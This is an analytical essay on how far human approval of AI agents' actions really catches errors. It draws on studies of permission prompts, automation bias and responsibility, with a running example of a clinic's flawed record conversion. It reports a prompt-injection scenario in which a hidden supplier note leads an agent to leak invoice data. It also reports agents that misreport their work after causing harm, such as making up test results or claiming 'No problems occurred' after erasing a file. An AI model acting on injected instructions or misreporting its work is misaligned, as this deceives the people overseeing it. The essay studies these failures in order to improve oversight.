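In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently does not guarantee attention, although the difference may arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey relies on developers' own accounts, but it gives a good reason to test each kind of approval separately, because an organisation that finds its staff review results well has learned little about how they answer permission prompts.

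### What a rejection rate leaves out

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan is in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause, before the user has turned to something else. But neither figure is evidence of scrutiny by itself.

Suppose that 3 of every 100 requests are bad. A reviewer who rejects exactly those three and a reviewer who rejects three at random both approve 97%, but the first has a responsiveness of 100 points and the second has a responsiveness of zero. The high approval rate in real use became worrying only when the experiment with the dangerous command showed how people respond to a clearly bad request. Similarly, a reviewer could reject 39% of plans without reading them. Users may also reject a safe plan because they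 have changed their minds or want to add a detail, and Anthropic's figure does not separate these rejections from corrections of mistakes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models that check recommendations, distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem it needs before rejecting the work. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will reject more bad proposals but also more good ones, without getting better at telling them apart. Setting reviewers a rejection target will probably make them more suspicious rather than more sensitive, because suspicion is much easier to increase.

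The measure therefore needs two shares, one for dangerous commands and one for safe commands. Anthropic's experiment provides only the first, because it did not record how often testers wrongly rejected safe commands.

### People who do not write software

The clinic manager is not a software developer, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a closer match. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

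Thirty-four participants approved or denied every action. They let through 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the others, which gives a responsiveness of about 54 points. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. The catch rate was much higher than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps partly because the descriptions were plain and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were also ones to refuse, which would keep most people alert.

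The participants also distinguished between kinds of overreach. Seven of the 34 allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the phone call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many travellers would be glad of it. If the participants approved the call because they wanted it, the score of 54 understates how well their decisions tracked their reasons.

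A second group of participants, who first set general rules for the agent, blocked about 20 percentage points less of its overreach than those who decided every action. When Yan asked how much control they felt they had, both groups reported high control, with no reliable difference. An assessor therefore learns very little about tracking by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

### Four ways to show the same request

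If approval responds poorly because prompts show users too little, better prompts should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 approval decisions. Each person used one of four approval screens and judged six legitimate and six malicious requests.

The researchers were interested in requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who remembers the restriction and knows where the file's contents came from can see that the request breaks it.

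A plain prompt briefly described the action. The next screen added the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log but connected them to show the consequence, stating that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that was allowed. The responsiveness scores in this table are calculated from the counts that Hossain and colleagues report.

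| Screen | Legitimate requests approved | Malicious requests approved | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 36.7 points |
| With exact arguments | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 46.7 points |
| With restriction and full log | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 55.0 points |
| With linked consequences | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 61.7 points |

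Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts, which raised the score by 18.3 points. Linking the facts added another 6.7 points, but the true effect of this step could be zero. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking reduced malicious approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. A rough calculation for the responsiveness score puts the gain from linking at 6.7 points, plus or minus 14, though it overstates the precision because it treats every decision as independent. The same calculation puts the whole rise from the plain prompt to linked consequences at 25 points, plus or minus 14, so the overall improvement is much more likely to be real.

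The linked screen did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the linked screen. One sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several intermediate versions.

Attention also takes time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with linked consequences. At that pace, a person who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on plain prompts or 55 minutes on linked ones. An organisation that introduces the linked prompts without allowing for the extra half hour should not expect them to score as well.

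### When dangerous actions are rare

Half of the requests in the four-screen study were malicious. In ordinary work the share is much smaller, which changes what approval achieves. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Without review, 1% of the actions that go ahead are dangerous.

We can now add a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and rejects 3% of ordinary ones, which is roughly how often Claude Code's users reject prompts. On average, the reviewer stops 1.36 of the 10 dangerous actions and approves the other 8.64, along with about 960 ordinary ones. Dangerous actions therefore make up 8.64 of about 969 approved actions, or 0.89%.

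| Review | Dangerous actions approved, of 10 | Ordinary actions approved, of 990 | Dangerous share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1.00% |
| Testers' catch rate, users' rejection rate | 8.64 | 960.3 | 0.89% |
| Plain prompt in the four-screen study | 5.50 | 907.5 | 0.60% |
| Linked consequences in the four-screen study | 2.42 | 849.8 | 0.28% |

The 0.89% figure combines rates from two populations. The catch rate comes from paid testers in an experiment, while the rejection rate comes from customers at work and covers all their prompts, not just the ordinary ones. The figure illustrates what would follow if one group of reviewers had both rates, and does not describe any actual group. Taken at face value, the two rates give a responsiveness of 10.6 points.

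When danger is rare, the danger left among approved actions is roughly the original danger multiplied by the share of bad proposals the reviewer approves and divided by the share of good ones. For the plain prompt, 55.0 divided by 91.7 is 0.6, so review leaves about six-tenths of the original danger. Rejecting more of everything doesn't help, because if both shares fall by half, their ratio stays the same and the approved actions are as dangerous as before.

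The best screen reduces the danger by almost three-quarters, but its users would reject about 148 of the 1,000 actions, and 140 of those would be ordinary. A reviewer who finds that 19 of every 20 rejections were unnecessary has a good reason to become less strict.

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers would do this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets that were sometimes common and sometimes rare. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a change in criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other things (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% made people four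 times as likely to miss a target when one appeared.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to mitigate.

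Reading an agent's request differs from searching an image, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with large effects are overrepresented in the literature. Still, the direction of the effect matters for the 0.28% in the table. Suppose people using the linked screen could tell good requests from bad as well as before, but began rejecting only 3% of ordinary ones. Under the standard signal detection model, they would catch about 46% of dangerous actions instead of 76%. Responsiveness would fall from 61.7 to about 43 points, and the dangerous share of approved actions would be 0.56%, twice the figure in the table.

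An organisation that wants to know its own catch rate therefore has to measure it under normal conditions. It could copy Evans and colleagues and plant bad requests among the real ones, with a safeguard like Anthropic's that prevents them from running even if approved. The planted requests should be rare, or the test will make reviewers more alert. The test will also take a while, because the result of a handful of planted requests is mostly luck.

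### The clinic's approval

The clinic manager makes a single decision, so there is no approval rate to calculate, but the conditionals still apply. Two versions of the conversion could be identical except that one merges the records of different patients who share a name and birth date. In both versions, the agent reports that all the tests passed. The manager would approve either one, so the approval has zero responsiveness to merged records.

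Other faults could have changed the manager's decision. If the script had lost 300 records, a test that counted records would have failed, the report would have shown the failure, and the manager would presumably have refused to go live. The approval depends on what the tests cover and the report includes. Because its responsiveness varies by fault, an assessor should name the fault being considered, starting with those that could do the most harm.

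The manager answers one important request and may give it full attention, so habituation does not explain this failure. The report reads the same whether or not records were merged, so even a careful reader could not detect the merging from it. A stricter manager would do no better, since refusing to go live would have blocked the correct version too. Reminders to be careful would not help. Better evidence could, though whether the manager could have obtained or understood it is a separate question.

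The system as a whole does not track the patients' reasons before the switch either, because neither the script nor any test distinguishes two such patients from one patient with two entries. The clinic can still undo a merge for thirty days, which makes the system somewhat responsive to those reasons, but only after the merge and only if someone notices the mistake.

The clinic could have tested the conversion without reading any code. Before the real run, a staff member could have copied the old database and added two invented patients with the same name and birth date, plus a second entry for one of them. A correct conversion would produce two patients from these entries, but the script would produce one. The test would reveal the script's mistake in the same way that a photo of a husky in the snow reveals the classifier's. Somebody would have had to think of the case first, but a receptionist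 who has booked appointments for two patients with the same name may be more likely to think of it than a programmer.

If the agent had passed that test by itself, because it had looked for such patients and kept them apart, the whole system would have responded to the patients' reasons on this point. The manager would have seen the same report that all the tests had passed and approved the work just as before, and the approval would still have added nothing.

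## Testing what a reviewer can know about work they cannot check

The clinic manager would have approved the agent's work whether or not it had merged records, because the agent's report read the same either way. An assessor who finds an approval like this should next ask what the reviewer could have known.

### Missing information and missing expertise

An attentive reviewer may fail to tell good work from bad because they lack information or expertise. A programmer who sees only "all tests passed" lacks information. A manager who receives the whole script has the information, since the script contains the mistake, but lacks the expertise to find it.

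Permission prompts often give even experts too little information. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also gives the example of an agent running "cargo build", a routine command for compiling a program, on a project that relies on a malicious package. The package secretly reads the user's private login key, and a security engineer would learn no more from the prompt than a beginner would.

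A reviewer's expertise matters even when nothing is hidden. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described accepting plausible results without checking them, sometimes realising this only when something went wrong. The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants could read the requirements and the code, and run the code on their own examples. The instructions also warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

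Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners fixed it in 17% of their cases, intermediate programmers in 39% and advanced programmers in 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they rise with experience, as one would expect. Even the advanced programmers handed over their work with the defect unfixed in more than 40% of cases.

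A reviewer who lacks information needs a better display. In the four-screen study, most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. But more detail may not help a reviewer who lacks expertise, who needs either help from someone who can judge the work or a check whose result they can understand.

### Epistemic dependence

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, call the reviewer's predicament epistemic dependence, meaning that a person would find it difficult to verify a system's outputs independently. Dependence comes in degrees, and a lack of time can also cause it. For example, recruiters who use HireVue's software receive a score for each job interview. They could watch the recording and judge for themselves, but they usually have too little time.

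A reviewer may understand how a system works and still depend on it. Suppose an algorithm chooses between two answers by tossing a coin. A user could understand it completely without being able to tell whether today's answer is right. A programmer who followed every line of the clinic's script would learn that it combines entries with the same name and birth date, but would also need the clinic's old records to find out whether that rule had merged two different people's entries.

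A user might learn from experience that a system is right 95 times in 100, but this does not show whether the output on the screen is one of the five it gets wrong. Some users never learn even that rate. Recruiters, for instance, do not see how well candidates wrongly rejected by the software would have done.

Dependence does no harm while the system is right, so it is easy to overlook. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use a norm of practical reasoning, a rule about what people may use as a reason for acting, to explain what goes wrong when the system errs. On a popular version of this norm, people should act only on what they know. Since nobody can know something false, a manager who goes live because "the conversion is correct" breaks the norm if the conversion is faulty, even if the belief was sensible.

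A person can break the norm without being blameworthy. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of someone who goes to the fridge for milk they bought yesterday, unaware that somebody has stolen it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a weaker norm that requires only a justified belief. Under that norm, a reviewer who follows a generally reliable system does nothing wrong, even when the system makes a mistake. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply that organisations use these systems to make good decisions, so whichever norm is right, reviewers should have contrary information available when an output is wrong.

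### Two kinds of defeater

Philosophers call such information a defeater, because it reduces a person's justification for believing something. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is wrong. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case, though the output may still be right.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp illustrate both kinds of defeater with the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a military plane. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system, so it picked up a different aircraft at an Iranian base. A warning about the range would have been an undercutting defeater. The crew had a rebutting defeater, the commercial flight schedule, but the operator who consulted it was confused by the area's four time zones and overlooked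 the flight. Other screens showed the plane climbing, though an attacker would have been descending, but they were far from the screen that tracked its path. The case shows that a defeater is of little use unless it reaches the person who decides in a form they can take in.

Some invented numbers show how the two kinds would affect the clinic manager. Suppose the manager is initially 80% confident that the script has merged no two patients, and assumes that the tests would catch nine out of ten such mistakes and always pass a correct conversion. A report that all tests passed is then ten times as likely if the conversion is correct than if it is faulty, so the manager's confidence should rise to about 98%.

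Now somebody points out that no test included two patients with the same name and birth date. This is an undercutting defeater, because a faulty conversion would have passed just as surely as a correct one. The report is no longer evidence for either, so confidence should fall back to 80%. If a receptionist instead finds one patient's appointments in another patient's record, that is a rebutting defeater, and confidence should fall to zero.

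Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite a measure of support, preferred by the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, that captures the effect of the undercutting defeater:

**support = log [ p(report | correct) / p(report | faulty) ]**

With base-ten logarithms, the support in this example starts at 1 and falls to 0 once the manager learns what the tests left out.

### The Dutch tax agency

In 2013 the Dutch tax agency began using an algorithm that gave benefit applications a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. An official made the final decision on whether to treat an applicant as suspicious, so there was a human in the loop. But management had deliberately given officials as little information as possible. The officials saw only whether the system had labelled an application as suspicious, with no reasons and nothing to check the label against, and they frequently followed it.

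The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the agency's use of dual nationality in these risk models was unlawful and discriminatory. The affair played an important part in the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021. The officials presumably lacked information rather than the skill to assess an application.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that designers list the ways a system can go wrong and look for a defeater for each, much as engineers do with mechanical failures. They name five: general inaccuracy, changes in the world since training, relevant facts the system never receives, bias, and spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal basis. They know of no ready tool for detecting spurious correlations, beyond consulting the scientific literature before building the system. The table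 lists some of their proposals for the other four, with counterparts for the clinic that extend their idea to an agent's work.

| Source of error | Possible defeater at the tax agency | Counterpart at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | Evidence that the applicant has lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years | A comparison of the new records with the old database |
| Changes in the world | Notice that fraudsters have abandoned the methods that the algorithm learned to detect | Notice that this database differs from those on which the agent's method has worked before |
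| Missing facts | Documents from the applicant or the childcare provider | A receptionist's knowledge that two patients share a name |
| Bias | Notice that a different nationality alone would have changed the result | A check on whether patients with common surnames suffer more mistakes |

Nobody has shown that these proposals would have changed the officials' decisions. They could also introduce new errors, since an official who sees that someone has paid taxes for years may approve a real fraudster. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) warns that too many defeaters could leave the whole judgment to the reviewer again, who might then ignore them or treat them as a formality. It therefore makes sense to start with the faults that would do the most harm.

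### Why the agent's own report is not enough

A reviewer can most easily look for a defeater in the agent's own report, but the mistaken assumption that caused a fault can also keep it out of the report. The clinic's script assumes that a shared name and birth date mean one person. If the agent relied on that assumption when it wrote the tests, they would not include a case in which it fails. If asked to check its work again, the agent might well give the same answer.

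*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports how agents reacted after something went wrong. Among the reports of harm in which the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the damage in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by making up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. All these cases involved harm or a demonstrated attack, so they do not show how often agents misreport their work in general. But a reviewer needs a defeater precisely when something has gone wrong, and in most of these cases the agent's account did not supply one.

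Reading the agent's reasoning may not make up for being unable to check its work. Monitors typically review both an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

An agent's explanation can still be evidence of a problem in its work. Suppose the manager had asked how the script decides that two entries belong to the same patient, and the agent had answered "by name and birth date". A receptionist might have seen at once that two different patients could share both. The manager could have treated the answer as a warning without trusting the agent's assurance that the records were correct.

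Other evidence can come from a source the agent does not control, rather than from the agent's description of what it did. The researchers who collected the 290 reports also built a file system that records what each command changes and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. At the clinic, the file system could show which files the script had altered, but not whether a combined record belonged to one person or two.

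### Showing reviewers more of the work

Many products show the reviewer a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, often with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people find errors with a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user.

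In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could intervene whenever they liked. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a cookery website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The task requires no special expertise, but participants struggled because the one important fact lay in a long, repetitive trace.

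The second study therefore tried three kinds of summary. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent may have carried out a step badly.

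For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
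| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in accuracy. Their averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they caught no more errors with the new one, and it left them more confident in the errors they missed. The two additional correct judgments came from right answers, which participants had twice rejected with the ordinary trace. With only 12 participants, the effects on time and confidence are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

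The design of the display suggests why confidence might have risen. The researchers prepared the list by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display did too. They suspect that the rows of green ticks may have reassured people. The links made it easier to check the original websites, but the ticks added no independent evidence. Participants could also browse the web freely with both displays, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

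The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could test the work directly. They did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, but examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came about in other ways, one of them through reading the code.

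In one task, the agent had to write code to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this defect, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Someone who understands refunds could suggest that test without knowing anything about programming.

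In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can look like verification without adding an independent judgment about where the code might fail.

### Automation bias

People often attribute failures like these to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues restrict the term to cases where contrary evidence was accessible. They distinguish a weak form, in which a person follows the system without consulting that evidence, from a strong form, in which the person has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway.

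They describe a simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. For the strong form, they cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one with an error 38 times.

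The pathologists also illustrate an objection to the strong form, which is that someone who doubts their own judgment may be rational to follow a system that is usually better. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's data includes too few people with such incomes, but accepts its high-risk label because the AI has generally been accurate. The officer is ignoring an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the label is reliable for this applicant, so the AI's general record does not justify following it in this case.

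By this standard, the clinic manager was not biased. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with reasonable effort, recognise it as contradictory. The manager had no such evidence, and neither did the Dutch officials. A programmer who had the code and the requirements but relied only on the compulsory checks comes closer to the weak form. Training and reminders might help a biased reviewer but cannot help a dependent one. The difference between bias and dependence also affects who is to blame for a missed error, which is a question for the tracing condition.

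Even reviewers with good evidence tend to stop looking at it when a system rarely fails. Research on pilots, drivers and plant operators has repeatedly found this among experts as well as novices. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough to win people's trust but still makes serious mistakes. Supervisors stay alert when a machine often makes mistakes, and their lapses of attention matter little when it almost never does.

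*Looks Fine to Me* contains a hint of the same effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a decision, it makes little sense to ask a human whether the computer decided correctly. That person, she wrote, "has been given an impossible task". Greater vigilance would not help, because the person would still depend on the computer's judgment.

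### Relying on doctors and engineers

People routinely make sensible decisions that depend on work they cannot check, such as a surgeon's operation or the calculations behind a bridge. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp themselves draw on accounts of relying on experts, in which a person has good reason to believe a claim but cannot assess it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that it may be rational to defer to a machine that reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify. A critic could fairly ask why a manager who trusts an accountant should not trust an AI agent.

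Part of the answer is that people don't have to rely only on an expert's word. A surgeon has a track record with similar operations, and the hospital can see how the patients fared. Agents have track records too. In one set of tests in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they succeeded at 99% of 112 routine tasks. But a track record is useful only for judging similar work, and only if people find out about the failures. A clinic that never discovers its merged records will count the conversion as a success. The developer may also replace the underlying model, and then part of the track record belongs to a different system.

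Independent inspection also supports trust. Examiners license surgeons, and a second engineer may review the design of a bridge. AISI tests some of the most advanced models before their release, but these tests examine a model in general, not one clinic's conversion. A freelance programmer could inspect the conversion by reviewing the script and comparing the databases, which might take only a few hours, but the clinic would have to arrange it.

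Experts also face liability. A negligent surgeon may have to pay damages or lose the right to practise, which encourages care and gives the patient some recourse. An agent has no money or licence to lose. Its developer or the clinic may be liable instead, and that can encourage precautions, but the developer's staff probably know nothing about this particular job.

In some settings, agents may already have enough support of this kind. A firm may have as much reason to rely on an agent as on a human contractor if it has used that agent for hundreds of similar conversions, has had an outsider inspect a sample, and has a contract under which the supplier pays for mistakes. The clinic had no comparable support for its first conversion.

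Approving work does not give people control over it, even when they have good reason to trust whoever did it. A patient who consents to an operation decides whether it takes place, but the surgeon controls how it is done. Similarly, a manager with good reason to trust an agent can control whether the script goes live but not whether it keeps patients apart. The comparison with experts shows that people can reasonably accept work they cannot check, but that their protection then comes from the track record, the inspection and the liability, and very little from the approval.

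### A cheap check for the clinic

The clinic manager lacked both information and expertise. But besides testing the script on invented patients, the clinic could have compared real patients' records with the original entries, which were still in the old system.

A receptionist could have exported the old patient list to a spreadsheet, sorted it by name and birth date, and marked the entries that matched on both. Some would be duplicates for one patient, but those with different addresses or phone numbers might belong to different people. The receptionist could then look up the doubtful pairs in the new system and, if necessary, ring the patients. Ten pairs at three minutes each would take half an hour. A single record containing two people's appointments would be a rebutting defeater from the clinic's own data, and the manager could understand it immediately.

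Checking records at random would work far less well. Suppose the script had merged two pairs, which would affect four of the 4,000 patients. A reviewer who checked 50 patients at random would have about a 5% chance of including any of the four. For a 95% chance, they would need to check about 2,100. The sorted list works better because it directs the reviewer to the patients the script could have confused.

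The clinic would have had to do this before going live and give the manager the result along with the agent's report. The manager's approval would then have depended on whether the script had merged different patients' records. It would still not have depended on whether there were other faults, such as appointments moved by an hour, which would need a separate check.

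## Testing whether someone understands the system and answers for it

Anyone who spent half an hour checking a sorted patient list would have found the merged records, so patients could fairly ask whose job it was to arrange that check. Their question falls under the tracing condition rather than the tracking condition, which concerns how the system behaves. Tracing concerns whether anyone behind the system understood what it might do and saw themselves as responsible for its actions.

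### The two clauses

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for at least one person, among everyone who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system, who meets both of these clauses:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- They see, or are in a position to see, that other people may be justified in blaming them, or in reacting to them morally in some other way, given what the system does and what their own role is.

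Someone who understands the system and answers for it has the knowledge and the motive to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore regard tracing as a safeguard as well as a way to find someone to blame after an accident.

The first clause requires knowledge of the system, but not of every output. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which proposes a framework for AI-assisted research in ethics, uses a stricter version of tracing, in which the person directing the work must have understood what the AI produced and endorse it as their own. The clinic manager would fail that version because they cannot read the script. Under the original clause, they would need to know what kinds of mistake the agent makes and what its tests can miss, which a person can know without reading code.

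### Responsibility that leads back to an earlier choice

The idea of tracing comes from cases in which someone causes harm when they are no longer fit to be responsible. A drunk driver may be too impaired to respond to anything on the road, but they are still responsible for a serious accident because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive and could cause one. The same reasoning can clear a driver if someone else tampered with the brakes or secretly drugged the driver's tea, because responsibility then traces back to that person.

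Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people and a machine. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias had already doubted that it would work for machines that learn. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts, people normally trace a machine's error to its designers or owners because they control how it operates, but Matthias argued that this makes less sense once a machine learns from its own experience.

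Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a person can know that a system is unpredictable and still be responsible for using it. They give the example of a car company manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. This resembles settling an important matter by tossing a coin. But the reply works only if the person knows how unpredictable the system is, and someone who reads "all tests passed" may not know that.

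### The duty to check beforehand

If responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice, people have a reason to examine a system before they depend on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with the collision avoidance system in a modern aircraft, which makes the plane swerve away from others. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but may override it in some circumstances, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding their own system.

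Suppose a pilot discovers during an emergency that the system will not let them avoid a collision. By then, there may be nothing they can do. But before the flight, the pilot had a duty to check whether the system would let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. If they could have done this and did not, they are responsible for the collision because of that omission.

Pilots cannot check everything and rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people fails to do their part, responsibility may fall on them instead of the pilot. Designers have a corresponding duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

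Someone who will approve an agent's work should be able to say how they would discover a mistake in time to stop the agent. A reviewer who can't should arrange a check, ask for help or decline the role. An employer can make checking impossible by allowing no time for it. A developer can make it difficult by supplying only a summary and an approval button, or easier by letting customers try a conversion on a copy of their data and by listing what the tests left out.

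### When knowledge and responsibility fall to different people

One person has to meet both clauses at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody intends to misuse it. Between them, the programmers and commanders have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires, but no individual has both. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, and there is arguably a responsibility gap.

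The case also helps to show what "in a position to understand" means. The commanders fail the condition even though they could presumably have learned the weapon's limits if someone had trained them. A person evidently needs training or information that lets them learn a system's limits in practice, and being able to learn them in principle is not enough.

The same split could occur at the clinic. Suppose the people involved saw things like this:

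| | Knows what the agent may get wrong | Accepts having to answer for the records |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers | Yes, in general | No, because the customer approves the conversion |
| Clinic's director | No, relies on the developer's reputation | Only vaguely, because the manager is handling it |
| Clinic manager | No, takes the passed tests as proof | Yes |

The approval button helps produce this split, even if everyone acts in good faith. The engineers know that an agent may build its own mistaken assumptions into its tests, but their product has a human approve the agent's work before it goes live, so they regard the final check as the customer's job. The manager sees an approval request after the tests have passed and assumes that the checking is finished. Each side relies on the other for the same check, and once the manager clicks the button, both think it has been done.

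The manager's sense of responsibility may also weaken. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite arguments that people who rely more and more on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences. A strict rule that the approver is responsible might not prevent this, because people can have an obligation without feeling that the system's actions are their own.

One well-informed person who takes responsibility would repair the split, and it need not be the person who approves the agent's work. A records technician could fill the role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version of the condition also requires the person to have the capacity to fulfil their role, and it applies to each of the system's relevant actions. An engineer at the developer who knows the agent's limits and worries about patients would therefore struggle to fill the role for every customer, because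 an engineer who has never heard of this clinic can do very little about its records.

### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when responsibility is unclear, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

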